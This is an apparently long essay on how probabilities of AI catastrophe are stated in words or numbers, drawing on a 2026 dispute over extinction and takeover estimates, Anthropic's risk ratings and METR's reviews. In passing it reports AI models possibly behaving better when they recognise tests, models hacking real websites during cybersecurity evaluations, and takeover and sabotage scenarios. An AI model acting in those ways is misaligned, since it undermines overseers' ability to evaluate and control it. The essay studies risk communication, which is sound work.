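# How the wording of catastrophic probabilities affects what AI risk people accept

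## Chance, severity and what makes a risk acceptable

An AI catastrophe is harm caused by artificial intelligence on a very large scale, up to the death of everyone alive. AI developers, forecasters, officials and journalists state estimates of its probability in different forms. Some use a verbal qualifier, such as "very low" or "high". Others give a number ("10%", "1 in 30 million") or compare the danger with a more familiar one, such as nuclear war. The form matters because people use these estimates to judge whether the risk is worth running, and the same danger can seem different to them when it is described in different words.

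### The September 2026 dispute

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and gave his reasons in a thread on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) and "gambling with our lives", and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence, that is, getting it to pursue the goals its makers intend. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Hubinger on the chance that AI kills all humans: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade".

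Coxon's thread had 169 million views by 13 September, according to paddo (2026) in *I Agree With Jacob*. Researchers had issued similar warnings for years without reaching many people outside the field. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, argues that the thread reached more people because a year of AI breakthroughs and security incidents had made the public more willing to listen.

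Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* attributes the uproar that followed to different readings of the same number. Inside a lab, a 10% chance of doom can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology with no precedent, while people outside heard a safety alarm that would stop them boarding a plane. This is probably only half right about the insiders, who have also expressed alarm. Hubinger wrote that he and his colleagues "earnestly believe" AI could kill everyone, and a colleague, Samuel Marks, wrote that more senior employees were more concerned. Someone may be alarmed because they cannot rule out a disaster, so a single figure can express both uncertainty and alarm, and readers could not tell from Hubinger's post how much of each he intended.

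Readers interpreted the posts in their own ways. *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (Gold, 2026) objects that most people who hear "10%" from an alignment lead will take it for an expert estimate, although nobody has ever observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one. The computer scientist Cal Newport treated the posts as a threat rather than a forecast in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*.

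Two months later Paul Christiano, another prominent researcher, gave a warning that described the probability with a word instead of a number. He helped invent the technique of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers, and he had joined the board of OpenAI's foundation in September. On 9 November he opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto by saying that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reported the sentence for Forbes Australia without a numerical probability.

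### What a complete risk statement contains

Neither statement gives all six things a reader needs to know to act on a warning: what event the speaker means, how bad it would be, what period the warning covers, how probable the event is, whose estimate it is, and how firm the estimate is.

| Part | Hubinger's post | Christiano's sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Event | AI kills all humans, by a route left open | An AI takeover, undefined |
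| Severity | Everyone dies | Missing |
| Period | The next decade | The next three years |
| Probability | Over 10%, with no upper limit | "High" |
| Whose estimate | Hubinger's own ("I personally") | Christiano's own ("I think") |
| Firmness | Missing | Missing |

*Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes the definition of a takeover from Christiano's lecture, in which AI systems pursue their own goals and "call the shots", and people could no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military. Christiano thought it reasonably likely that many people would die in the process, but a takeover could also leave everyone alive and still end human self-determination. He roughly estimated that, if development continues as fast as possible, the chance of a takeover within three years is "something like a coin flip".

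A takeover is therefore a broader outcome than extinction, so nobody can compare Christiano's estimate with Hubinger's without allowing for the difference. The same problem affects the figures that circulated alongside them. Axios lists Geoffrey Hinton's 10% to 20% chance of human extinction next to Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", but these are estimates of different outcomes. Marks wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", which led Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, to ask what could be similarly bad.

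Benthall also asks what the hazard is. He uses a common formula in which risk is the product of a hazard's probability, the value of what is exposed to it, and how vulnerable that is. If an AI system helps someone build a lethal virus, the direct hazard is the virus, and the chance that it kills everyone depends on virology and public health, where AI researchers have no special standing. The objection has some force. A forecaster can still estimate the total chance of extinction without working out each route, but outsiders then have very little to check the estimate against. Speakers can at least say which event they mean, as Gowers (2026) does at the start of *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* by telling readers that "x-risk" will mean only extinction caused by AI.

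A statement can give the probability of a risk but leave out its severity. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* carried a line under the headline comparing the figure with the New York Jets' chances of reaching the playoffs. The two probabilities may well be close, but the joke works only because readers remember that one of the outcomes is human extinction.

Journalists changed the probability when they reported it. Hubinger's post gave ">10%", which is a minimum, but the headline of Maxwell (2026), *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, gave "10%". Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) called it "a non-zero chance", which would be equally true of one in a billion. Maxwell's summary also added a condition, "without proper safeguards", that is not in the post. Risk statements should include such conditions, because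 the chance depends on what people do. Christiano's coin-flip estimate, for example, assumed full speed, and he hoped the true figure was lower because he hoped governments would intervene.

Some headlines also blurred the line between personal and institutional views. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, specified that Hubinger's figure was personal, but Newport's title attributed the posts to the whole company. When Christiano gave a new estimate on a podcast on 16 November, he stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen. Constantin's (2026) headline, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, identified him by his board seat, although the article reported the caveat.

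Speakers most often leave out how firm their estimate is. *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) gives the best example of how to include it. Its main text mentions only "a meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control, but a footnote puts the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. The footnote explains that these figures express subjective belief and show roughly how big Christiano thinks the problem is, and that they don't come from a model that could produce precise or stable estimates. Without this caveat, a reader could have taken the 4% for a measurement and been badly misled. Christiano published the statement on 9 September. On 16 November, in an interview transcribed in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he put the risk of takeover over the next year at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". His one-year figure had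 more than doubled in ten weeks, after hundreds of new mathematical results from AI systems, among other things, had changed his view.

### Converting between periods

Hubinger's 10% and Christiano's 10% look the same in a headline, but one covers ten years and the other covers one year. Readers have to convert them to the same period to compare them.

Suppose that the chance of the event is q in every year. The chance of getting through one year safely is then 1 − q, and the chance of getting through n years is (1 − q) multiplied by itself n times. The event happens at some point in the n years with probability

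p = 1 − (1 − q)^n

and, working backwards, q = 1 − (1 − p)^(1/n). For a 10% chance over ten years, the tenth root of 0.9 is about 0.9895, so q is about 1.05% a year. Dividing 10% by ten gives nearly the same answer, but the shortcut breaks down when the chances are large. A yearly chance of 10% adds up to about 65% over ten years, and not to 100%.

| Estimate | As stated | Constant yearly chance |
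|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, September: extinction | Over 10% in ten years | Over 1.05% |
| Christiano, September: loss of control | 4% in one year | 4% |
| Christiano, September: loss of control | 15% in three years | 5.3% |
| Christiano, November: takeover | About 10% in one year | About 10% |
| Christiano, November: takeover at full speed | About 50% in three years | About 21% |

On this scale Christiano's 10% is more than nine times the floor that Hubinger set, though for a wider event.

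The formula assumes that every year is equally dangerous, but neither man seems to think so. A steady 4% a year would give 11.5% over three years. Christiano said 15%, which implies a chance of nearly 6% in each of the second and third years, if the first passes safely. According to Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?*, Hubinger called the risk from existing models "low" and placed the danger in future systems that might improve themselves. The 1.05% average then overstates the near-term risk and understates the later risk. If the chance were zero for five years and constant for the next five, the same 10% would mean about 2.1% a year in the second five years.

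Small errors in the period also change the implied yearly chance. Coxon wrote "by the end of the decade" and Hubinger wrote "within the next decade", but paddo conflated the two and reported that Hubinger had put extinction at over 10% "this decade". If the decade runs to the end of 2030, the period is a little over four years instead of ten, and the implied yearly chance rises from 1.05% to about 2.4%.

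### Three separate judgments

Evidence can help estimate how likely an event is and how bad it would be. Whether it is acceptable to take the risk depends on both, and also on what people stand to gain, who would bear the harm, what would happen if no one took the risk, and who has the right to decide.

The September dispute shows that people can broadly agree about a risk and still disagree about whether taking it is permissible. Hubinger agreed with Coxon that AI might kill everyone but stayed at Anthropic, while Coxon left the industry. Amodei said that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and then, as paddo points out, published a plan to keep building. Stanciuc says researchers who see the hazards carry on because they believe a competitor will move faster if they stop. Coxon thought that companies should not be making this decision alone, and more precise probabilities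 would not have settled that disagreement.

Multiplying the chance of a harm by its severity does not settle whether the risk is acceptable. Gowers calculates that cutting the probability of extinction by 0.1% would save over eight million lives in expectation, which is a good reason to work on reducing the risk. But the calculation does not establish whether a 0.1% chance of extinction is as bad as the certain deaths of eight million people. Many would consider the chance of extinction worse, because extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing.

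Speakers often say whether a risk is acceptable without saying how likely it is. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*, reports that OpenAI's chief executive told the Council that no level of catastrophic AI risk is acceptable. Taken literally, that forbids any system with any chance of causing a catastrophe, and nobody can show that a powerful system's chance is exactly zero. Christiano's September statement refers twice to reducing risk to "an acceptable level" without saying what that level is.

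Part of the difficulty is that "acceptable" covers several verdicts, which specialists in safety keep apart:

- An acceptable risk, in the strict sense, is one that people are content to run as it stands, without asking for further reductions.
- A tolerable risk is one that people put up with for the sake of a benefit, provided that someone keeps it under control and reduces it where practicable. Road traffic is an everyday example.
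- A de minimis risk is one that people treat as too small to need any action or justification, such as the radiation dose from eating a banana.

In ordinary speech, "acceptable" often includes tolerable risks as well as de minimis ones. This matters because a company owes the public continued effort to reduce a tolerable risk but owes nothing for a de minimis one.

Judging whether a risk is acceptable requires a measure of it, and two are common. Individual risk is the chance per year that a hazard kills a given person. Societal risk is the chance per year of an event that kills at least a given number of people. Regulators in some industries set numerical limits on one or both. For example, a dam might have a 1% chance of failing each year and sit above a valley of a million people, a thousand of whom would die if it failed. The average individual risk in the valley would be 1 in 100,000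 a year, and higher for those who live just below the dam. The societal risk, for events that kill at least a thousand people, would be 1 in 100 a year.

In an extinction event the two measures give the same number, because every living person, wherever they live and whether or not they use AI, bears a risk equal to the chance of the event itself. At a constant 1.05% a year, that is about 1 in 95 per person each year. Only the societal measure distinguishes a hazard that kills one person in a thousand every year, in separate accidents, from a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance that everyone dies together, because the individual risk is the same in both cases.

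People disagree about whether to state the chance of an AI catastrophe in words, in numbers or by comparison when the estimates are as uncertain as Christiano admits in his footnote. They also disagree about where to draw the line between a risk that society may tolerate and one that it should refuse, and whether to define that line by probability.

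## The case for verbal ratings, and how AI companies use them

The simplest argument for verbal ratings is that they don't suggest more precision than the speaker has. A figure of 4% suggests that the speaker can tell it from 3% or 6%, but almost nobody estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe can do that, because there are no past cases to count. Christiano needed a footnote to stop readers from taking his 4% for a measurement. "Low" needs no such footnote, and because the speaker's knowledge is vague, a vague word may describe it more honestly than an exact figure.

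Words can also convey how firm the evidence is. "We cannot rule it out" and "there is a small chance" could both describe a 2% probability, but the first suggests that the speaker knows little, and the second suggests that the speaker has some basis for an estimate. Listeners pick up these hints without any training in statistics. A speaker who uses a number has to add a range or an explanation to convey the same thing, and journalists tend to drop these, as they did when Hubinger's ">10%" became "10%".

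In a 1993 survey by the psychologist Thomas Wallsten and colleagues, most people preferred to express probabilities in words but to receive them as numbers, so the survey only partly supports verbal ratings. But an expert who would refuse to give a number may be willing to say "unlikely", and a group that cannot agree on a number may agree on a word. A rough category is also enough for many decisions. A company that would hold back any model whose risk was above "low" does not need to know whether the chance is 1 in 2,000 or 1 in 3,000.

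The trouble is that people can agree on a word without agreeing on anything else, as the CIA discovered in 1951.

### Sherman Kent and the fixed scales

In March of that year the agency's Office of National Estimates concluded that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia in 1951 was "a serious possibility". A few days later the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked Sherman Kent, a historian who helped to run the office, what odds he and his colleagues had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the official, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the board members who had approved the wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

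Kent told this story in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*, where he also proposed that analysts keep using words but assign each one a fixed range of probabilities. "Probable", for example, would mean 75%, give or take about 12 points. He wanted to keep "possible" for events that might happen but whose odds the analysts could not estimate. Some colleagues, whom Kent called "poets", resisted. They thought that a writer in so speculative a field could hope to convey only a broad impression, and that using a number would be claiming too much. Their view was close to the modern case for words. The agencies did not adopt Kent's scale, but US intelligence later adopted one like it.

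That scale is in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), which sets standards for analysts across the US intelligence agencies. Its 2015 version divides the range from 1% to 99% into seven bands. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, gave its report authors a similar scale in 2010.

| Kent (1964) | ICD 203 (2015) | IPCC (2010), main terms |
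|---|---|---|
| Almost certain: 87–99% | Almost certain: 95–99% | Virtually certain: 99–100% |
| – | Very likely: 80–95% | Very likely: 90–100% |
| Probable: 63–87% | Likely: 55–80% | Likely: 66–100% |
| Chances about even: 40–60% | Roughly even chance: 45–55% | About as likely as not: 33–66% |
| Probably not: 20–40% | Unlikely: 20–45% | Unlikely: 0–33% |
| – | Very unlikely: 5–20% | Very unlikely: 0–10% |
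| Almost certainly not: 2–12% | Almost no chance: 1–5% | Exceptionally unlikely: 0–1% |

The same word covers different probabilities on different scales. A US intelligence analyst would call a 40% chance "unlikely", while a climate scientist using the IPCC's scale would call it "about as likely as not". The IPCC's bands also overlap, unlike the American ones. A 3% chance is only "almost no chance" on the American scale, but it is both "unlikely" and "very unlikely" on the IPCC's, so an author who writes "unlikely" there has not ruled out a chance close to zero.

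Both schemes separate the probability of an event from the strength of the evidence. Under ICD 203, analysts must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. The IPCC rates confidence on a second scale, based on how good the evidence is and how far experts agree. That scale has five steps from "very low" to "very high", so "very low" on the IPCC's scales is a level of confidence, not a probability.

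Neither scheme suits rare catastrophes. The American scale has no term for a chance below 1%, and the IPCC's "exceptionally unlikely" covers both 1 in 200 and 1 in 200 million. Most people would care a great deal about that difference if the danger could kill everyone. A scale for AI catastrophes would need several more terms for chances below 1%. Even then, experiments with the IPCC's terms suggest that many readers would not interpret the terms as the scale defines them.

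### Anthropic's first ratings

A verbal rating is a qualifier that an organisation gives as its official assessment of a risk. Anthropic has published a series of them since October 2025, starting with *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. In it, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed sabotage risk, their term for the risk that an AI model, acting on its own and against its makers' intentions, does something that contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. They looked mainly at Claude Opus 4, the company's most capable model when they began writing, and found the risk "very low, but not completely negligible".

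The second half of that phrase implies that the company did not treat the risk as small enough to ignore and still had to work on reducing it. The rating described the existing level of risk without claiming that it met a level fixed in advance, which is why Bowman and colleagues said they chose the title "risk report".

Anthropic also gave no range for "very low". METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the pilot. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation of the rating, which is that the models "do not pose a significant risk" of such actions. "Significant" is also undefined, so readers learn that the risk lies somewhere between negligible and significant, but not where either begins. The rating also doesn't specify a time period. Anthropic's full report (2025) relies largely on evidence up to 20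 August 2025, so readers know the date of the assessment but not how far ahead it looks.

METR and an internal review by Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger both endorsed the assessed level of risk. Less than a year later, Hubinger posted his figure of more than 10%. The two judgments are consistent, because the rating covered only models that existed in the summer of 2025. But a member of the public who saw only "very low" from the company and ">10%" from its head of alignment science could reasonably have thought one of them was misleading.

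Anthropic then extended its ratings to other dangers. Its February *Risk Report* (2026), the first under a new version of Anthropic's safety policy, gave four ratings, mostly about Claude Opus 4.6, the company's most capable model at the time.

| Danger | Rating, February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sabotage by AI models that have access to an organisation's systems | Very low but not negligible |
| AI that automates research and development (R&D), so that technology advances dangerously fast | Very low |
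| Help for individuals or small groups who want known types of chemical or biological weapons | Very low but not negligible |
| Help for better-resourced groups who want novel chemical or biological weapons | Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty |

The last rating conveys both the level of the risk and how shaky the assessment is, as defenders of verbal ratings say words can. The table as a whole is less clear. Anthropic wrote that it assesses both the marginal risk of its own systems and the risk if every developer had similar models and practices, but it published only one rating for each danger, with no numerical range. Just below the table, it summed up all four risks as "low", although it had rated three of them "very low". So "low" was sometimes a separate grade above "very low" and sometimes a term that included it. Anthropic concluded from these ratings that its work to date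 passed "a societal cost-benefit test".

The company did put a number on one phrase. It was concerned with sabotage that could cause "a very large increase" in the likelihood of a global catastrophe, which a footnote defined as a proportional increase of 50% or more. Such an increase could take the probability from 2% to 3%, or from 0.002% to 0.003%. The footnote doesn't give the starting probability, so it doesn't help readers work out what "very low" means.

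Anthropic also described when it would use particular ratings. If models could not reliably carry out complex technical tasks, and people closely reviewed all their work, it would consider catastrophic sabotage "very unlikely". If models routinely did the work of senior technical staff with very little oversight, it would consider it "highly plausible". This is a reasonable alternative to a numerical scale, because outsiders can check which description is closer to the truth. But Anthropic described only the two ends of the scale, and its own use of its models fell somewhere between them.

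### METR's reviews of "very low"

METR reviewed two of the February assessments and came to different views of how well Anthropic had supported them. In March METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible", but it thought several of Anthropic's supporting claims were weak without more analysis. It also worried that the model might have behaved better in tests because it recognised them as tests.

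In May, METR was more critical of the "very low" rating for automated R&D, finding that the report did not adequately support it. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because it had too few respondents and its questions were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", and its argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before it could do all of the work. METR's updated version, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, kept the finding that the report did not adequately support the rating.

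Even so, METR agreed that the risk was very low, based on evidence from after the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a whole field. It would probably have disagreed on Anthropic's evidence alone. The March verdict also relied on hindsight, since METR said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Anyone judging the ratings on release day would not have had this evidence.

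Readers therefore could not tell from the words "very low" whether a rating was well supported. The IPCC uses its second scale to make this distinction. In the IPCC's terms, METR might have accepted "very unlikely" for R&D while giving Anthropic's original evidence only low confidence.

### From "very low" to "low"

The models improved over the next few months. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April for a model called Claude Mythos Preview, rated the risk very low but higher than for previous models. The company evidently thought the risk had grown, but not enough to justify using the next word. Because it had only two words in use, it had to add a comparison, from which readers could learn that the risk had risen but not by how much.

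Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which describes the models and their safety test results, at first rated alignment risk "low" in its summary and "very low" in its body. On 25 June Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary to "very low". Seven weeks later the company deliberately changed its rating to "low". The error in the summary would have been easier to notice if the ratings had been numbers, such as 1% and 0.01%.

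In its August *Risk Report* (2026), which covered Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal model known as Model 2, Anthropic deliberately raised its rating for "misalignment in high-stakes settings", the category that replaced sabotage, from "very low" to "low". According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company attributed the change to "recent incident disclosures related to model behavior in cybersecurity evaluations". These evaluations tested hacking ability, and in three cases Anthropic's models had hacked real websites, as Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Yet the company added that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'".

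This looks odd at first. If the arguments still support "very low", why write "low"? The Next Web explains the change as a response to uncertainty and not to new evidence. But the incidents were evidence, and what they changed was how far Anthropic could trust its own reasoning. This is a good reason to raise an estimate, as some invented figures show. Suppose that a company's safety arguments, if sound, put the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 100,000. Suppose also that there is a 5% chance that the arguments are badly wrong, and that the true chance would then be 1 in 100. The overall chance is

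0.95 × 0.00001 + 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0005,

or about 1 in 2,000. That is fifty times the figure from the arguments alone, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that they are wrong. When a risk is supposed to be tiny, a little doubt about the reasoning can matter more than the reasoning.

Anthropic was therefore right to let its doubts affect the rating, but readers cannot tell from "low" whether the company thinks its models have become more dangerous or has become less sure of its methods. In February it had separated the two with the phrase "but with substantial uncertainty", and something similar would have helped in August. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reported a rise in risk in its headline, but added further down that the company was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in its earlier assessments, because its most concrete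 tests could no longer register improvements.

Anthropic had one of its own models review the draft with access to internal documents, and published the review. According to the review, as quoted by The Next Web, the decision to raise the rating "was genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. Without a definition of "low", they had no agreed test for settling the dispute, and they may have disagreed about the danger or only about which word to use.

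The August report also changed an earlier rating. In February Anthropic had rated the risk from chemical and biological weapons without knowing that its filters against such misuse had been off for the contractors who give feedback on its models. The gap lasted eleven months. When the company searched the conversations, it found no clearly concerning misuse, and it thought the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk. But the discovery suggested an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". The Next Web reports that Anthropic now considers the February risk to have been "low", rather than the "very low" it published. This must refer to known types of weapon, since the rating for novel ones was already "low".

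Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the correction. The first rating was wrong because the assessors did not know about the gap, and neither different wording nor a number would have fixed that. But with numbers, readers could have seen the size of the correction, whereas a change from "very low" to "low" could be a doubling or a hundredfold increase.

Two METR reviews of the August report followed in the autumn. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal version and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions and METR changed none of its conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarizes that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

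The second review, of automated R&D, drew on much more non-public data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low. The rating in February had been "very low". But METR also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for R&D, a capability threshold that the company had recently reworded. The two judgments are compatible, since an early warning is supposed to come while the risk is still low. Readers can therefore learn little from a rating about what a company ought to do next.

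### Combining words

Anthropic reached its August rating for misalignment by combining smaller judgments, nearly all of them expressed in words. As Mowshowitz describes the method, the company defines risk as the total expected catastrophic harm that its safeguards fail to prevent. It divides this risk into several kinds of misalignment and judges how probable each is, how much harm each would do, and what fraction of that harm would get past the safeguards. The overall "low" therefore rates probability and severity together, not probability alone.

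Splitting a problem up like this is sensible, but words do not multiply well. Suppose that "low" means anything from 1% to 10%, and that a catastrophe requires three independent things to go wrong, each with a "low" probability. If all three are at the bottom of the range, the chance of a catastrophe is

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001, or 1 in a million.

If all three are at the top, it is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000.

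Each word leaves room for a tenfold disagreement, so two experts could agree on all three words and still differ by a factor of a thousand on the answer. In general, if a word covers the range from a to b, the product of n such factors lies between a^n and b^n, so the uncertainty grows with each step. Fixed scales reduce this uncertainty but do not remove it. Three factors that are "very unlikely" in the ICD 203 sense (5% to 20%) give anything from 1 in 8,000 to 1 in 125. Three that are "very unlikely" in the IPCC's sense (0% to 10%) give anything from 0 to 1 in 1,000.

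All of these ranges assume that the factors are independent, which they probably are not in Anthropic's argument. The company's first claim is that its models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", roughly the ability to do much harm unnoticed. As Mowshowitz notes, Anthropic concedes in the report that if this claim is false, many of the others fail too. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the first claim is false, in which case each of the three things has a 50% chance of going wrong, and that otherwise each has a 3% chance. Each then has an overall probability of about 5.4%, well within the range for "low". Multiplying the three as if they were independent gives about 1 in 6,500. The true chance that all three go wrong is about 1 in 160, well above the 1 in 1,000 that looked like the worst case.

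The same worry applies when Anthropic gives several reasons for one conclusion. Anthropic judged it "very unlikely" that its models have severe, widespread and undetected misalignment, based on four claims. Two of these make such misalignment "unlikely" and two only "somewhat unlikely". Several weak reasons can add up to a strong one only to the extent that they are independent. If all four claims assume that the company would notice misbehaviour, they provide less support than their number suggests.

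Verbal ratings cause a different problem when any one of several events would be enough for a catastrophe, because the combined chance then grows with each event instead of shrinking. Anthropic lists eight pathways by which misalignment could lead to disaster. If each had a "low" chance in the sense used here (1% to 10%), and they were independent, the chance of at least one would be between about 8% (1 − 0.99^8) and about 57% (1 − 0.9^8), so eight low risks could together be more likely than not. Anthropic presumably has much smaller probabilities in mind, but whatever range it means, the total risk is at least as large as the largest single risk.

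Anthropic's ratings do not always follow this rule. In the 2025 pilot, Bowman and colleagues described several kinds of sabotage risk as "low" but rated the overall risk "very low". In August Anthropic rated the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment "low", and Mowshowitz points out that this alone makes the overall risk at least "low". If so, the company's arguments could not have supported "very low", and the rise that its senior staff argued over followed from that one rating. But "low" in that claim may have been a general term that includes "very low", as it was in the February summary, in which case there is no contradiction. Anthropic could clarify which it meant by publishing a probability range for each term.

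## The case for numbers: what readers take "unlikely" and "low" to mean

Publishing a probability range for each term helps only the readers who look it up. The main argument for numbers is that everyone else has to guess what the term means, and their guesses differ widely. Psychologists have tested this mostly with terms from climate science and intelligence analysis, because those fields have official definitions to compare the guesses with. Applying the results to AI catastrophes takes some inference, but AI companies use much the same words.

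### How readers interpret the official terms

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, showed 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois 13 sentences based on an IPCC report. Each sentence contained a term such as "very likely" or "unlikely", and the volunteers estimated the probability the report's authors had in mind. Some volunteers saw only the sentences, some could also open the IPCC's table of definitions, and the rest saw a range of percentages beside each term.

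| Term | IPCC definition | Median estimate without a range beside the term | Median estimate with a range beside the term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 33% | 17% |

Without the IPCC's numerical ranges, the typical volunteer took both "unlikely" and "very unlikely" to mean a one-in-three chance, more than three times the IPCC's upper limit for "very unlikely". A quarter took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. Adding the ranges cut the share of estimates outside the IPCC's definitions only from 53% to 41%.

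The figures for the low terms probably exaggerate the problem. The researchers wanted each main term to appear in three sentences, so they rewrote some by swapping "likely" for "unlikely". Three of the six sentences with a low term then had a double negative, such as one saying that heat waves were very unlikely not to become more frequent. A volunteer who missed one negative would have answered near the wrong end of the scale. Simpler questions produce lower answers. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) asked people what "unlikely" meant on its own, and the average answer was 22%.

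Even so, a much larger study in 2014 found the same general pattern. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes the study, which covered almost 11,000 people in 25 samples and 17 languages. In every sample, people interpreted the IPCC's probability terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Putting a numerical range beside each term reduced the gap and made interpretations more alike across languages, which matters for a warning meant for the whole world.

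Budescu partly blames the IPCC's definitions, which limit "very unlikely" and "very likely" to the bottom and top 10% of the probability scale. In everyday use, both phrases cover a much wider range. Definitions based on everyday use matched about 40% of the answers from British and Australian participants, compared with 26% for the IPCC's. Better definitions would therefore help, but most readers would still misunderstand them.

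If readers treat statements about AI in the same way, vague words weaken both reassurances and warnings. A risk that a company calls "very low" will sound larger than the company meant, and one that a researcher calls "high" will sound smaller. The error can be very large for rare events. Someone who thinks a 1-in-10,000 chance is 5% overestimates it by a factor of 500.

### Words, numbers or both

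Wintle and colleagues also tested where the numbers should go. They showed 924 people, about half of them in Australia, eight statements from US intelligence reports that used the terms in ICD 203. Participants gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability they thought each author meant. The researchers then calculated how much each participant's range overlapped with the official one, dividing the part the two ranges shared by the total span of both. For example, if someone took "very unlikely" to mean 1% to 15%, and the official range is 5% to 20%, the ranges share 10 of 19 percentage points, an overlap of 53%.

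| Format | Average overlap with the official range | Best estimates inside the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 59% |
| Link to a table of definitions | 39% | 64% |
| Range that appears when the mouse is over the word | 40% | 65% |
| Range in brackets after the word | 66% | 82% |

Fewer than half of the people with a link to the table opened it, and those who did opened it for an average of only two of the eight statements. A scale in an appendix is therefore only slightly better than no scale. The success of the brackets is partly trivial, since participants had the answer in front of them, but that is also why giving a number helps readers, who don't have to guess what the author meant. More surprisingly, 18% of best estimates still fell outside the range shown on the screen.

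A 2021 experiment tested whether a probability word helps readers who already have a number. About 1,200 adults in Canada and the United States saw NATO's scale, on which "unlikely" means 10% to 40% and "likely" means 60% to 90%. They then read a fictional intelligence forecast about whether half of a group of 1,000 displaced civilians would survive. Some saw the probability only as a word, some only as a range and some as both. Those who saw only a range were as accurate as those who saw both, on all three measures of accuracy.

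The people given only a word did much worse. Their median estimates for "unlikely" and "likely" were both close to 50%, although they had seen the definitions moments before. Many answered exactly 50%, perhaps to mean "I don't know". When the researchers left out everyone who answered 50%, the medians moved into NATO's ranges. But about a tenth of the words-only group gave 50% as their lowest, best and highest estimate, which suggests that they didn't connect the words with numbers at all. This had nothing to do with their skill at arithmetic, so words are not necessarily the safer choice for people who struggle with numbers.

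Adding a word to a figure may even make people's estimates of risk less accurate. In a 2016 study of how to describe the side effects of a cancer treatment, Knapp and colleagues compared a figure alone ("up to 1 in 10") with a figure preceded by a term such as "common". People overestimated the risk in both cases, but by far more when the word was included.

Verbal probabilities can also mislead readers when several experts agree. In *Combining verbal forecasts* (2022), Mislavsky and Gaertig describe an experiment in which people heard from two advisers. When both advisers gave a 30% to 39% chance, people concluded that this range was about right, but when both said "rather unlikely", people tended to think the event was less likely than either adviser had said. METR's agreement with Anthropic's "very low" could likewise make the risk seem smaller than either organisation believed. That would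 be a mistake, since METR was reviewing much of the same evidence that Anthropic had used.

### Very small chances

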